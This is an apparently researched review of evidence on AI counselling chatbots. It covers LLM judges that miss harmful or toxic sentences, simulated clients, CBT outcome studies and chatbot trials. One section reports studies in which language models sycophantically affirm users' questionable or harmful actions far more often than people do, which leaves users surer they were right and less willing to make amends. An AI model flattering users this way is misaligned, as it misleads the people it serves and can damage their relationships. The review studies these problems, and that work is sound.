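The judge's score of about 0.35 is very poor, but it doesn't show that warm wording made the judge too lenient. A third of the replies were harmful, so a program that called every reply harmless would score 0.40, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49 on average. A judge could score about 0.35 by missing every harmful reply and wrongly flagging a fifth of the harmless ones as harmful. It could also get about the same score by catching every harmful reply and flagging nine-tenths of the harmless ones, which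 would make it far too strict.

Han and colleagues kept the wording similar and changed the content, and found that the judge could not reliably tell good content from bad. To learn whether warmth raises the judge's scores, they would have had to keep the content the same and make the wording warmer. A judge that ignores content might well rely on style, but it might also give almost every reply the same verdict.

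Han and colleagues also ran tests on a separate set of 36 items, using a different input format. A language model judging the text directly scored 0.739 and got 27 of the 36 right. The researchers' main graph-based method scored only 0.270, and a version recalibrated for the task scored 0.456. Language models can evidently detect the clinical direction of a reply in some formats, but the set was too small for the exact score to mean much.

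Their first benchmark shows that a program can score well on tests of this kind without understanding the dialogue. It had 3,000 passages of dialogue labelled harmful, neutral or productive, and their best system scored 0.935. But a program given only background information, such as which collection a passage came from, scored 0.995, and another that only counted words and word pairs scored above 0.92. The researchers reported these checks themselves, and they made the matched set because the way they had built the passages revealed the labels. The low scores of several published judge models on the first benchmark deserve the same caution as the high scores of the researchers' own systems.

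### Judges that score higher than clinicians

In CounselBench, Li and colleagues compared judges with people more directly by having eight language models score the same answers that the mental health professionals had scored, using the same criteria. The models consistently gave higher scores than the professionals did. They often gave answers written by language models perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency, and they gave almost every answer the best possible mark for toxicity, including some answers that professionals had found dismissive or harmful.

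The judges were just as poor at identifying the faulty sentences. Li and colleagues collected the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged and checked how many each judge also flagged. Seven of the eight judges found none of the toxic sentences. No judge found any of the factual errors in the answers by GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The judges did a little better on medical advice, but none found more than 37.5% of it in any source's answers, and some of these percentages are based on very few sentences.

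Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, appeared biased towards machine-written text. It caught 61.3% of the factual errors flagged in human therapists' answers but none of those flagged in language models' answers. The therapists wrote more informally, so the difference could be due to the polish of the models' answers, but it could also be due to the kinds of error the therapists made.

All eight judges ranked Gemini's answers above GPT-4's for overall quality, although the professionals found GPT-4's clearly more empathetic. This suggests that the judges were rewarding something other than empathy as professionals see it. They may simply have marked GPT-4 down for its many refusals. Li and colleagues stress that the professionals ranked Gemini last among the three models, but its overall score was almost level with GPT-4's, so this is hardly a serious disagreement about quality.

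Li and colleagues found that these judges were lenient and missed problems, but they did not change the wording of any answer, so their results don't show that fluent wording was the cause. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier.

### Clients who give in too easily

Smooth wording could also raise a score less directly, by influencing the client instead of the judge. Many researchers test counsellor models on simulated clients, and Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clients Stop Following* that these clients are too agreeable. A simulated client may resist for a few turns and then adopt whatever the counsellor suggests. A judge reading the transcript sees this as progress and gives the counsellor credit for it.

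Qin and colleagues built a simulated client that is harder to win over. Before each answer, the simulation checks whether the counsellor has touched on one of the client's underlying beliefs and whether the counsellor's approach confirms the client's fears. If so, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject. They tested 19 counsellor models with these clients and with ordinary, cooperative ones, and used DeepSeek V3.2 to score the sessions. The table shows some of the scores on a version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale that apparently runs to 10. Qin and colleagues report the scores for resistant clients and the change for cooperative ones, but don't define the sign of the change, so the last column uses the interpretation that best fits their description.

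| Counsellor | Type | Resistant clients | Cooperative clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 9.33 | 8.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 | General | 8.60 | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | General | 8.33 | 7.13 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | General | 7.86 | 7.44 |
| SimPsyBot | Counselling | 5.50 | 7.11 |
| SoulChat2 | Counselling | 5.39 | 7.06 |
| CAMEL | Counselling | 4.70 | 6.20 |

Cooperative clients seem to inflate the counselling models' scores. Ten of the eleven existing counselling models scored higher with cooperative clients, some by more than 1.5 points. The four general-purpose models, which presumably write most fluently, all scored lower with them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliant clients mainly benefit fluent models.

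Qin and colleagues found that, with resistant clients, the general-purpose models mostly explained psychology or asked for information, and the clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns. The researchers interpret this as avoiding the difficult subject and conclude that the judge rewarded fluency and avoidance. They may be right, but a skilled therapist can also meet little resistance because the client feels understood.

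The four licensed CBT practitioners in the study rated only six systems, two existing counselling models and four versions of the researchers' own system, STREAMS. None was a general-purpose model working alone, so the practitioners' ratings can't show whether the judge overrated such models. Qin and colleagues write that these ratings directly contradict the judge's ranking, but of the six systems, the one the practitioners rated highest also received the judge's highest score on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Another reason for caution about the automated scores is that DeepSeek V3.2 was the judge, played the clients, and was one of the counsellors.

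### A change of writer with the same strategist

The STREAMS system provides something closer to the causal test, although Qin and colleagues do not present it that way. One part of the system chooses a strategy for each turn, such as clarifying or confronting, and the other writes the reply. In one version a specially trained model writes the replies, and in another GPT-5.4 writes them, while the part that chooses the strategy stays the same.

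| Rating, with resistant clients | Trained writer | GPT-5.4 as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Cognitive Therapy Scale | 7.87 | 8.94 |
| Judge: therapeutic alliance | 5.19 | 4.96 |
| Practitioners: effective strategies (1–5) | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| Practitioners: staying on core issues (1–5) | 4.27 | 4.28 |
| Practitioners: progress after resistance (1–5) | 3.51 | 4.05 |

Changing the writer raised the judge's score on the Cognitive Therapy Scale by more than a point but barely changed the practitioners' ratings of the strategies. This would fit a judge whose score reflected good writing rather than good technique. However, the practitioners also saw more progress with GPT-5.4, and the judge's alliance score fell slightly. GPT-5.4 may have carried out the same strategy better, for example by choosing a more useful question. The judge and the practitioners also used different scales, so the sizes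 of the changes are not directly comparable.

### How far the causal claim holds

Fluent, warm wording plausibly raises human ratings of therapeutic quality, but this is unproven. The Ruben experiment shows that people rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it, so their ratings reflect more than clinical content. In the head-injury example, people preferred the warmer reply overall, although it scored slightly lower for information. But none of the studies described here gave people the same clinical content in plain and polished versions. Most of the human ratings also concerned medical advice or general helpfulness, so they provide very little evidence on whether raters will credit a warm reply with examining a distorted thought when it has not.

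The evidence of problems is stronger for LLM judges, which can miss harmful content when the wording is matched and score answers more generously than clinicians do. These findings are good reasons not to rely on a judge alone for clinical quality, but they don't show that better writing itself raises a judge's score. The STREAMS comparison comes closest to showing that, and it involves only one judge and one system.

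To test the effect of wording properly, researchers could rewrite each of Han and colleagues' matched replies in a plain style and a warm style, have clinicians confirm that the clinical content had not changed, and show the versions at random to lay people, clinicians and LLM judges. If the gentle reply that calls the user "limited" scored higher for cognitive work than a blunt reply making the same suggestion, the difference would be due to the wording.

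## Whether missing cognitive work leaves people worse off

A clinician who marks a reply low for cognitive work is in effect predicting that it will help less than a better reply would. But the employee with the harsh manager might get over a bad week equally well after either reply. To test the prediction, researchers have to measure people's symptoms, beliefs or behaviour afterwards, because ratings of text can't show whether a reply helped. As Quartz pointed out, the raters in the best-known studies had no personal stake in the answers, and even Herbener and colleagues, who gave distressed students real sessions, scored the chatbot's skill from transcripts.

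Psychotherapy researchers have studied human therapists for decades and have found that clients' recovery is linked more consistently to their relationship with the therapist than to the therapist's skill, a result that critics of warm chatbots would not expect.

### The relationship and recovery

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. Patients with a stronger therapeutic alliance tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 for therapy over the internet. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, a correlation of that size accounts for about 8% of the differences in outcome. The link was modest but very consistent. It held across types of therapy, patients and countries, and only 2% of the 295 results were negative. In another 2018 meta-analysis, Robert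 Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and outcome.

Defenders of warm replies can fairly cite the empathy figure, but the alliance figure measures more than warmth. A typical questionnaire item is "We agree on what is important for me to work on". Flückiger and colleagues also write that a rater can identify a particular sentence as empathic, but the alliance develops over the whole course of working together.

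Their example comes from the fifth session of CBT with a man who worries too much. He has been keeping a diary of his thoughts and calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether he means the thoughts or the diary. The man gradually reveals that he is afraid of what an honest look at himself might turn up, and the therapist asks whether his wife is reading the diary. The therapist is friendly throughout, but he strengthens the alliance mainly by finding out what is getting in the way of the cognitive work. A chatbot that answered "That sounds really frustrating" and moved on would have been warm but would not have found out about the man's fear.

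Sympathy may also help by encouraging clients to say more, since a therapist can't examine a thought that the client never mentions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, analysed 1,573 transcribed sessions with 37 clients. Clients revealed slightly more about themselves after an empathic remark or an exploratory question (a standardised effect of 0.086 for each). Rapport in the previous session made no detectable difference to how much they revealed. Clients who reveal more don't necessarily get better, however.

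### Skill and recovery

Researchers who study technique distinguish adherence (whether therapists use the methods their therapy prescribes) from competence (how well they use them). Trained raters score both from recordings, and researchers check whether the patients of higher-scoring therapists improve more.

| What was scored | Source | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, face-to-face therapy | Flückiger and colleagues, 2018 | 0.28 |
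| Adherence, various therapies | Meta-analysis from 2010 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Competence, various therapies | Meta-analysis from 2010 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Competence, various therapies | Meta-analysis from 2022 | 0.17 |
| Competence, CBT only, all outcomes | Meta-analysis from 2014 | 0.24 |
| Competence, CBT only, depression | Meta-analysis from 2014 | 0.38 |

The 2010 figures come from *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, by Webb, Derubeis and Barber. They thought adherence and competence might "play little role in determining symptom change", but warned that results varied a lot between studies. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, and found a small link between competence and outcomes but none for adherence. They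 suspect that some early studies diluted the result by using crude measures of skill, such as how often a therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation.

Even the newer figure of 0.17 is uncertain, because it appeared only in studies that treated every patient as independent. Patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes, and studies that allowed for this found no significant link. The CBT figures, which Power and colleagues cite from an earlier review, are the most favourable to critics of chatbots, since 0.38 is higher than the figure for the alliance. But that review included only seven studies.

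None of these numbers measures cognitive work alone. Competence scores, such as the total on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, usually include relational skill, so a therapist can score well partly through warmth. Webb and colleagues found a weaker link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance. Competent therapists may get better results mainly because their patients like working with them. But skilful technique may also lead patients to trust the therapist, in which case controlling for the alliance removes part of technique's effect.

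### Why the correlations can't settle it

Patients who start to feel better may come to like their therapist more, so a good alliance could result from improvement. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* examined the timing in 98 patients who had CBT for depression. The quality of the alliance in week 5 was not significantly related to how much patients had improved by then or to how much they improved later. These results don't rule out an effect in either direction. The correlation with earlier improvement was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.43, a range that includes both no link and one stronger than the 0.28 in the large meta-analysis.

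Some patients are also easier to treat than others. A hopeful patient with supportive friends may get on well with the therapist, answer questions readily and recover, which makes both warmth and technique look effective. But if a therapist asks more Socratic questions when a patient is stuck, the patients who get the most questioning may improve least, even if every question helps.

Goldberg and colleagues found that warmth and technique tend to go together in human therapists, so it is hard to tell which one helps clients improve.

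The most important limitation in applying these studies to chatbots may be their narrow range of therapists. Therapists in clinical trials are usually trained and supervised, so the studies compare adequate therapists with good ones. Even if those two groups get similar results, that doesn't show that a counsellor who never examines a belief would do just as well, because the data would include very few such therapists.

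### Removing the cognitive part of CBT

A stronger test is to randomly assign patients to CBT with or without its cognitive part. In the best-known trial of this kind, published in 1996, the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues divided 150 adults with major depression into three groups. The first received only behavioural activation, which helps people return to rewarding activities. The second also worked on automatic thoughts, and the third received the full treatment, including work on core beliefs. The three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and six months later.

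This result counts against the view that a depressed person has to examine distorted thoughts to recover. But with about 50 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. It also doesn't show that warmth is enough, because the patients who had only behavioural activation still had a therapist who planned activities with them and followed up on what happened. Those activities can change beliefs too. A man who is sure that nobody wants his company, and who then has a pleasant lunch with a colleague, has evidence against that belief even if no therapist questioned it.

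Other evidence suggests that distorted thinking can improve without much direct challenge. *The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking*, a meta-analysis, found that CBT reduced such thinking, but not significantly more than other psychotherapies or medication did. One interpretation is that people recover because their thinking changes, and that several treatments can change it. Another is that distorted thinking is a symptom that fades as the depression lifts. A warm reply would have to change the person's thinking to help under the first interpretation, but under the second it might help without addressing the distorted belief.

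*Symptom-specific effects of counselling for depression compared to cognitive–behavioural therapy* reports that, in routine care, counselling seemed to act directly on thoughts of being a failure, whereas CBT seemed to act on worry and trouble relaxing. One would expect CBT to do better with "I'm a failure", since it is meant to examine thoughts like that. But the results changed a good deal depending on whether the researchers measured improvement from the first session or the second, so the pattern may not be reliable.

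The clearest result in favour of cognitive work comes from trials in chronic fatigue syndrome. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* compared trials that had used different combinations of CBT components. At follow-up, typically after 48 weeks, cognitive restructuring was the only component with consistent benefits for fatigue, physical function and depression, though its effect on depression was small (0.65 points). Relaxation and problem-solving appeared to make physical function worse, so a component that seems pleasant or sensible may still do harm. The thoughts that therapists address in chronic fatigue may be quite different from "everyone at the office thinks I'm useless", so this result applies only loosely here.

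### Socratic questioning and the following week

PsyPost's *Socratic questioning* (2015) describes a study of that one technique by Justin Braun and colleagues at Ohio State University, who followed 55 patients through 16 weeks of cognitive therapy for depression. The patients filled in a depression questionnaire at the start of every session. The researchers watched recordings of the first three sessions and estimated how much Socratic questioning the therapist had used.

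In one example of what the researchers were looking for, a man believes he is a total failure because his marriage ended in divorce. The therapist asks whether everyone who has been divorced is a failure, how a divorce makes someone a failure as a person, and what evidence there is that he has succeeded at anything.

Patients tended to improve more after sessions with more of this questioning. When a therapist used one standard deviation more of it, the patient's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, was about 1.5 points lower at the next session. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the quality of the therapeutic relationship, so how well patient and therapist got on does not fully explain it.

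This is some of the best evidence that cognitive work adds something to warmth. The questioning came before the improvement, so it is harder to argue that improvement caused the questioning. But patients who were about to improve may have given fuller answers, which encouraged the therapist to ask more. The benefit may also depend on the patient. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021), who also studied 55 adults, found a stronger link among clients with a pessimistic bias and among those not taking antidepressants. The first result makes sense, because people with a pessimistic bias have the most to gain from examining the evidence. However, 55 people is a small sample to divide into subgroups.

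Even a real effect from one session to the next might not last. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) reports that no research had tested whether Socratic questioning leads to more improvement by the end of therapy. Daniel Strunk, who worked with Braun, thinks that patients learn to question their own thoughts and keep doing so after treatment. If that is right, a chatbot that only comforts people might look fine after a week but worse after a year. None of the studies of single replies could detect that change.

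### Trials of therapy chatbots

Trials of chatbots measure how people feel afterwards, and the results for depression are fairly good. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did. Eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no benefit for anxiety (0.03 standard deviations).

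The size of these effects depends heavily on the comparison. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first trial of Woebot, in which students used the chatbot for two weeks. Their depression improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who only received information. A newer trial by Heinz and colleagues, which *The Digital Mirror* also discusses, had 210 participants with depression, anxiety or eating problems, some of whom used a generative chatbot for a month. It reported larger effects on depression, of about 0.85 to 0.90, but it compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. People who are waiting get no attention and know they are missing out, so almost any decent help should lead to better results than waiting.

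These trials can show that a chatbot helps, but not which part of it helps. Woebot offered cognitive restructuring along with behavioural activation, general teaching about mental health and some friendly company. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* used a more demanding comparison, assigning 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to an AI app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both were based on CBT, so the trial tests a way of delivering CBT, not whether the cognitive work in it matters.

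A small pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a chatbot closer to the kind that worries critics. Participants found it emotionally validating but still noticed that its conversations lacked depth, which critics expect warmth to conceal. Their symptoms of depression and anxiety still fell by a small to moderate amount. The pilot had no control group, so they might have improved without the chatbot, since people often start using such a tool when they feel unusually bad and then recover by themselves.

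### A structured chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

No published trial appears to have compared a warm chatbot with an equally warm one that also does cognitive work. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, where they divided 147 adults into three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, in which each session identifies a problem, then looks for a small step that would improve things. Another had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The third had no help.

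| Compared with no help | Structured chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9 questionnaire) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Well-being | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |

The figures are in standard deviations, and a negative number means fewer symptoms. The two chatbots' results did not differ significantly on any measure and were almost identical on the main depression questionnaire. Someone who thinks therapeutic method adds little to a sympathetic conversation could take this as support.

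The comparison between the structured chatbot and ChatGPT is weak evidence on whether missing cognitive work leaves people worse off, mainly because the structured chatbot didn't specialise in that work. It used solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards what they could do next, and a person can complete a session without ever asking whether a belief is true. ChatGPT was not limited to sympathy either. The researchers asked participants to talk to it as though it were a therapy chatbot, and it may well have questioned some of their beliefs.

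The groups were also small, with 44 people using one chatbot and 60 using the other. The margin of error on the difference between them is therefore roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, about as large as the benefit of either chatbot over no help. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all nine conversations, against 39% of those with the structured chatbot. A better method could easily look no better if fewer people stick with it. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, so the result may not apply to people with more severe or more fixed distortions.

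A direct test would give one model two sets of instructions. Both versions would be equally warm and give equally long replies, but only one would help people examine their beliefs. Clinicians would need to check that the conversations differed in this way, and researchers would have to follow people for months, since cognitive work is supposed to produce lasting change.

### Replies that tell people they are right

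The evidence is stronger for replies that endorse a doubtful belief than for replies that do not challenge it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure, about 49, appears to be the average of three results. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models did so 48% more, apparently meaning 48 percentage points, which would be more than twice as often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models took the user's side 51% of the time. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed 47%.

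These rates also count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the general advice questions, that was a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model, so the typical model openly approved of far fewer than nine in ten users. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones are less sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which most people would blame them, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable version, on scales from 1 to 7.

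| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair things | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

A single agreeable reply left people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after the agreeable reply, compared with 75% after the disapproving one.

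People rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality, even though these replies made people less willing to repair their relationships. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeable model again. Some called it "objective" or "honest". A developer who relied on these ratings would choose the agreeable model despite its effect on relationships.

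The first experiment also separated warmth from agreement. Half of the replies had a warm, human-sounding style and half a neutral, machine-like one, and disapproving replies could be as friendly as approving ones. The style made no significant difference to whether people felt they were right or wanted to make amends, but the reply's approval or disapproval did. A friendly tone in itself seems to do little harm here, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it agree with false beliefs more often.

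### From quarrels to distorted thoughts

These results apply most directly when a distorted thought is about other people. The sympathetic reply to the employee with the harsh manager endorsed both a belief about colleagues and a plan to resign. Cheng and colleagues also found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective, which is what the employee is missing. Something similar could happen in anxiety if a model approves of someone's decision to avoid parties or stop driving, though the experiments didn't test this.

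Many thoughts in depression are unflattering, whereas the participants believed they had behaved well and the agreeable model confirmed it. If a person thinks "I'm a total failure", a model that tends to please users would probably deny it. Cheng and colleagues count this as sycophancy too. One of their examples is a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told they did what was right for them. Such reassurance contradicts the distorted thought without helping the person examine it. It might help briefly or make no difference, and the experiments don't show which. Depressed people also may not prefer agreement, since it could mean hearing that they really are hopeless.

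The participants and the conflicts were also fairly ordinary. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers recruited American adults online and deliberately chose low-stakes situations for the live chat, such as leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable. They also chose ambiguous situations so that people's opinions could shift. Someone who has believed for twenty years that they are unlovable may be much harder to influence in either direction. The researchers asked about people's views straight after the conversation and did not measure depression or anxiety, so it isn't known whether the effect lasts or makes anyone ill.

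The comparison is another limitation. In the live chat, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither asked what happened before reaching a verdict, as a good CBT therapist would. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves, and the experiments don't show how a Socratic question would have compared with either model.

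Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If distressed people take sympathy the same way, a chatbot that only sympathises may strengthen a distorted belief without endorsing it. Someone might hear "That sounds so painful" as "Yes, they all despise you". This would weaken the argument that a kind reply does no harm even if it does no cognitive work.

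## Whether training can add cognitive work without losing warmth

In the most direct test so far of whether training can add cognitive work without losing warmth, Zhong and colleagues trained three small models to work on distorted thoughts. Human raters scored all three higher than the originals on both cognitive work and empathy. The result is encouraging, but the training and the scoring are based on the same ideas about good counselling, and the researchers have not yet run a clinical trial.

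### How the training works

Zhong and colleagues start from their labelled conversations. For each passage, experts recorded the type of distortion, its intensity (mild, moderate or severe) and the risk to the person's safety (low, medium or high).

A small program then learns which of ten strategies to use in response to each message. The options are empathic validation, eight CBT techniques and crisis intervention. The program learns by reinforcement learning: it tries a strategy with a simulated help-seeker, receives a number as a reward, and gradually comes to prefer the strategies that earn more. It does this for 100,000 practice episodes. The reward is a weighted sum:

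reward = w₁ × improvement + w₂ × strategy match + w₃ × safety

A language model scores improvement based on the quality of the counsellor's response and whether the help-seeker's thinking becomes less distorted over several turns. Fixed rules determine the scores for the other two parts. The table shows the scores these rules give, before weighting, to responses to catastrophizing when the person is not at risk.

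| Strategy | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-catastrophizing (the matching technique) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Empathic validation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Examining the evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any other CBT technique | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A person who is certain that missing one deadline will mean losing their job and then their flat, and who cannot question the thought at all, is catastrophizing severely. De-catastrophizing, which means planning for the worst case, scores 1.8 for matching the distortion and another 1.2 because the distortion is severe, for a total of 3.0. Validation scores only 0.2 as an acceptable fallback. If the person were at high risk, crisis intervention would score 4.0 and any other response would lose 1.0. A false alarm loses 2.0.

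In mild cases, where Zhong and colleagues favour active listening, the rules subtract 0.8 from the reward for using the matching technique. That reward is still five times the reward for validation, so the program will usually learn to choose technique over validation unless the improvement score outweighs the difference.

In the last stage, the program chooses a strategy for each message in the dataset and GPT-4o writes a reply that follows it. After people review and filter these replies, the researchers fine-tune a small model to produce both the experts' labels and the new reply. They calculate the error on each task separately and add the two errors, so that the long replies don't outweigh the short labels.

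The reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. The program receives the experts' labels, and a fixed table gives the matching technique for each distortion, so a simple lookup would always find the matching technique for a message with one distortion. The program chose it 73.6% of the time. Some of its other choices may have been sensible, since many passages contain several distortions and the improvement score can favour a different strategy. But neither reason justifies its errors on safety. The program also received the risk level, yet it ranked crisis intervention first in only 90.8% of 938 high-risk samples, when a written rule would have done so in all of them.

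### Human ratings before and after training

The table compares the human ratings of each original model with those of its trained CoPoLLM version.

| Model | Empathy | Cognitive Awareness | Bias Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75 → 4.30 | 2.40 → 3.59 | 2.07 → 3.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.69 → 4.30 | 2.08 → 3.50 | 1.71 → 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.11 → 4.35 | 2.69 → 3.39 | 2.52 → 3.25 |

For Qwen3-8B, the gap between empathy and Bias Guidance halved, from 1.68 points to 0.84. On Cognitive Awareness, all three models also rose above 3, the score for a reply that only sympathises. Their guidance still averages only about 3.3 to 3.5, a little better than generic advice but well short of Socratic questioning.

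The original models also had room to improve on empathy. Qwen2.5-7B, the warmest at the start, gained only 0.24 points in empathy. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the same training would preserve the warmth of a model that already scores near the top.

### Removing parts of the training

Besides the three altered versions of the trained Qwen3-8B discussed earlier, Zhong and colleagues made eight others, most of them also by removing one part of the method. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for five of these.

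| Version | Bias Guidance | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.78 | 4.18 |
| No reward for improvement | 2.47 | 4.19 |
| No reward for safety | 2.41 | 4.15 |
| No reward for strategy match | 2.21 | 3.39 |
| Random strategy when replying | 2.34 | 4.16 |
| No strategy when replying | 2.27 | 4.17 |

Guidance fell in all eleven versions, while empathy stayed within 0.26 points of the full method in ten of them. If cognitive work reduced warmth, a version that did less of it should have been noticeably warmer, but the largest rise in empathy was 0.09 points.

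The exception was the version without a reward for matching the technique to the distortion, where empathy fell by 0.79. Zhong and colleagues don't explain this drop. Rewarding technique seems to have helped empathy, which is the opposite of a trade-off. But the drop may be a quirk of one training run, since the paper reports a single score for each version and no margin of error.

A random strategy scored about the same for guidance as no strategy, and both scored roughly half a point below the full method. So the benefit seems to come from choosing a strategy that suits the distortion, rather than from simply using one.

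### Shared theory and a shared writer

The reward and the rubric both come from Beck's version of CBT. During training, the model learns to answer a labelled distortion with the technique that CBT recommends for it. The raters then see the label and give marks for addressing that distortion in a CBT style. High scores show that the model learned what its trainers wanted, but not whether people feel or think better afterwards. The research on human therapists found only a weak and uncertain link between competence and recovery.

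Another problem is that GPT-4o both wrote the training replies and scored the results. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the human ratings as a check, which is useful but limited. GPT-4o scored the trained Qwen3-8B 0.83 points higher for guidance than the original, while human raters scored it 1.39 points higher, so GPT-4o was not inflating the improvement.

But human raters may also like GPT-4o's writing. A small model trained to imitate a larger one will probably become more fluent and considerate whatever strategy it follows, which could account for much of the gain in empathy. To separate the effect of imitation from that of the strategy, the researchers could have trained the same small models on GPT-4o replies written without a chosen strategy. They could also have rated GPT-4o itself, with the table of matching techniques in its instructions. The comparison models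 included GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4o.

*TherapyGym* is a useful check because it used the Cognitive Therapy Scale instead of the Zhong rubric and did not use a table of matching techniques. A small model, Qwen3-4B, held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each finished conversation, and the training rewarded Qwen for high scores and penalised it for safety failures. The study's two CBT practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which.

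| Item, as a share of the maximum score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 38% | 67% |
| Understanding | 26% | 67% |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviours | 13% | 67% |
| Strategy for change | 9% | 59% |

Warmth and technique improved together here too. In an even smaller model, which only the automated judge scored, focus rose from 12% to 40% while interpersonal effectiveness barely changed (43% to 42%).

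The reward left out guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, two of the items closest to cognitive work, because the practitioners' scores for them agreed too little. The paper reports that the model improved on both anyway, but gains on items that experts can't score consistently are hard to trust. The model also started from a very low level, and the patients were simulated.

### Adding questions with a controller

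A developer may not need to retrain the whole model. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind CBT-Bench) describes a controller that plans each reply before a language model writes it. The controller first picks a type of move, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion. It then picks a style of Socratic question. For example, if the person uses an absolute word such as "always", it may choose a question about what exactly they mean. The language model receives both choices along with the conversation.

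Eight graduate students and a senior counsellor played clients and rated the models with and without the controller. The table also includes a score from 0 to 1 for how readily a model asks purposeful questions.

| Model | Questioning (0–1) | Professionalism (0–3) | Authenticity (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own 7B system | 0.56 → 0.97 | 2.64 → 2.79 | 2.69 → 2.82 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.09 → 0.96 | 2.50 → 2.64 | 2.48 → 2.54 |
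| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53 → 0.91 | 2.72 → 2.78 | 2.75 → 2.75 |

The models asked far more questions, but the human ratings rose only slightly. The ratings were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. The questions may also have been poorly chosen, since the controller picked the right style of question only 48.5% of the time. It picked the right type of move 72.1% of the time, but about 65% of the moves in its source data were questions, so a program that always chose "question" would have done nearly as well.

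Zhang and colleagues did not collect separate ratings for empathy. Their authenticity rating partly covers empathy, but also realism and consistency, so the steady scores are weak evidence that the models stayed warm.

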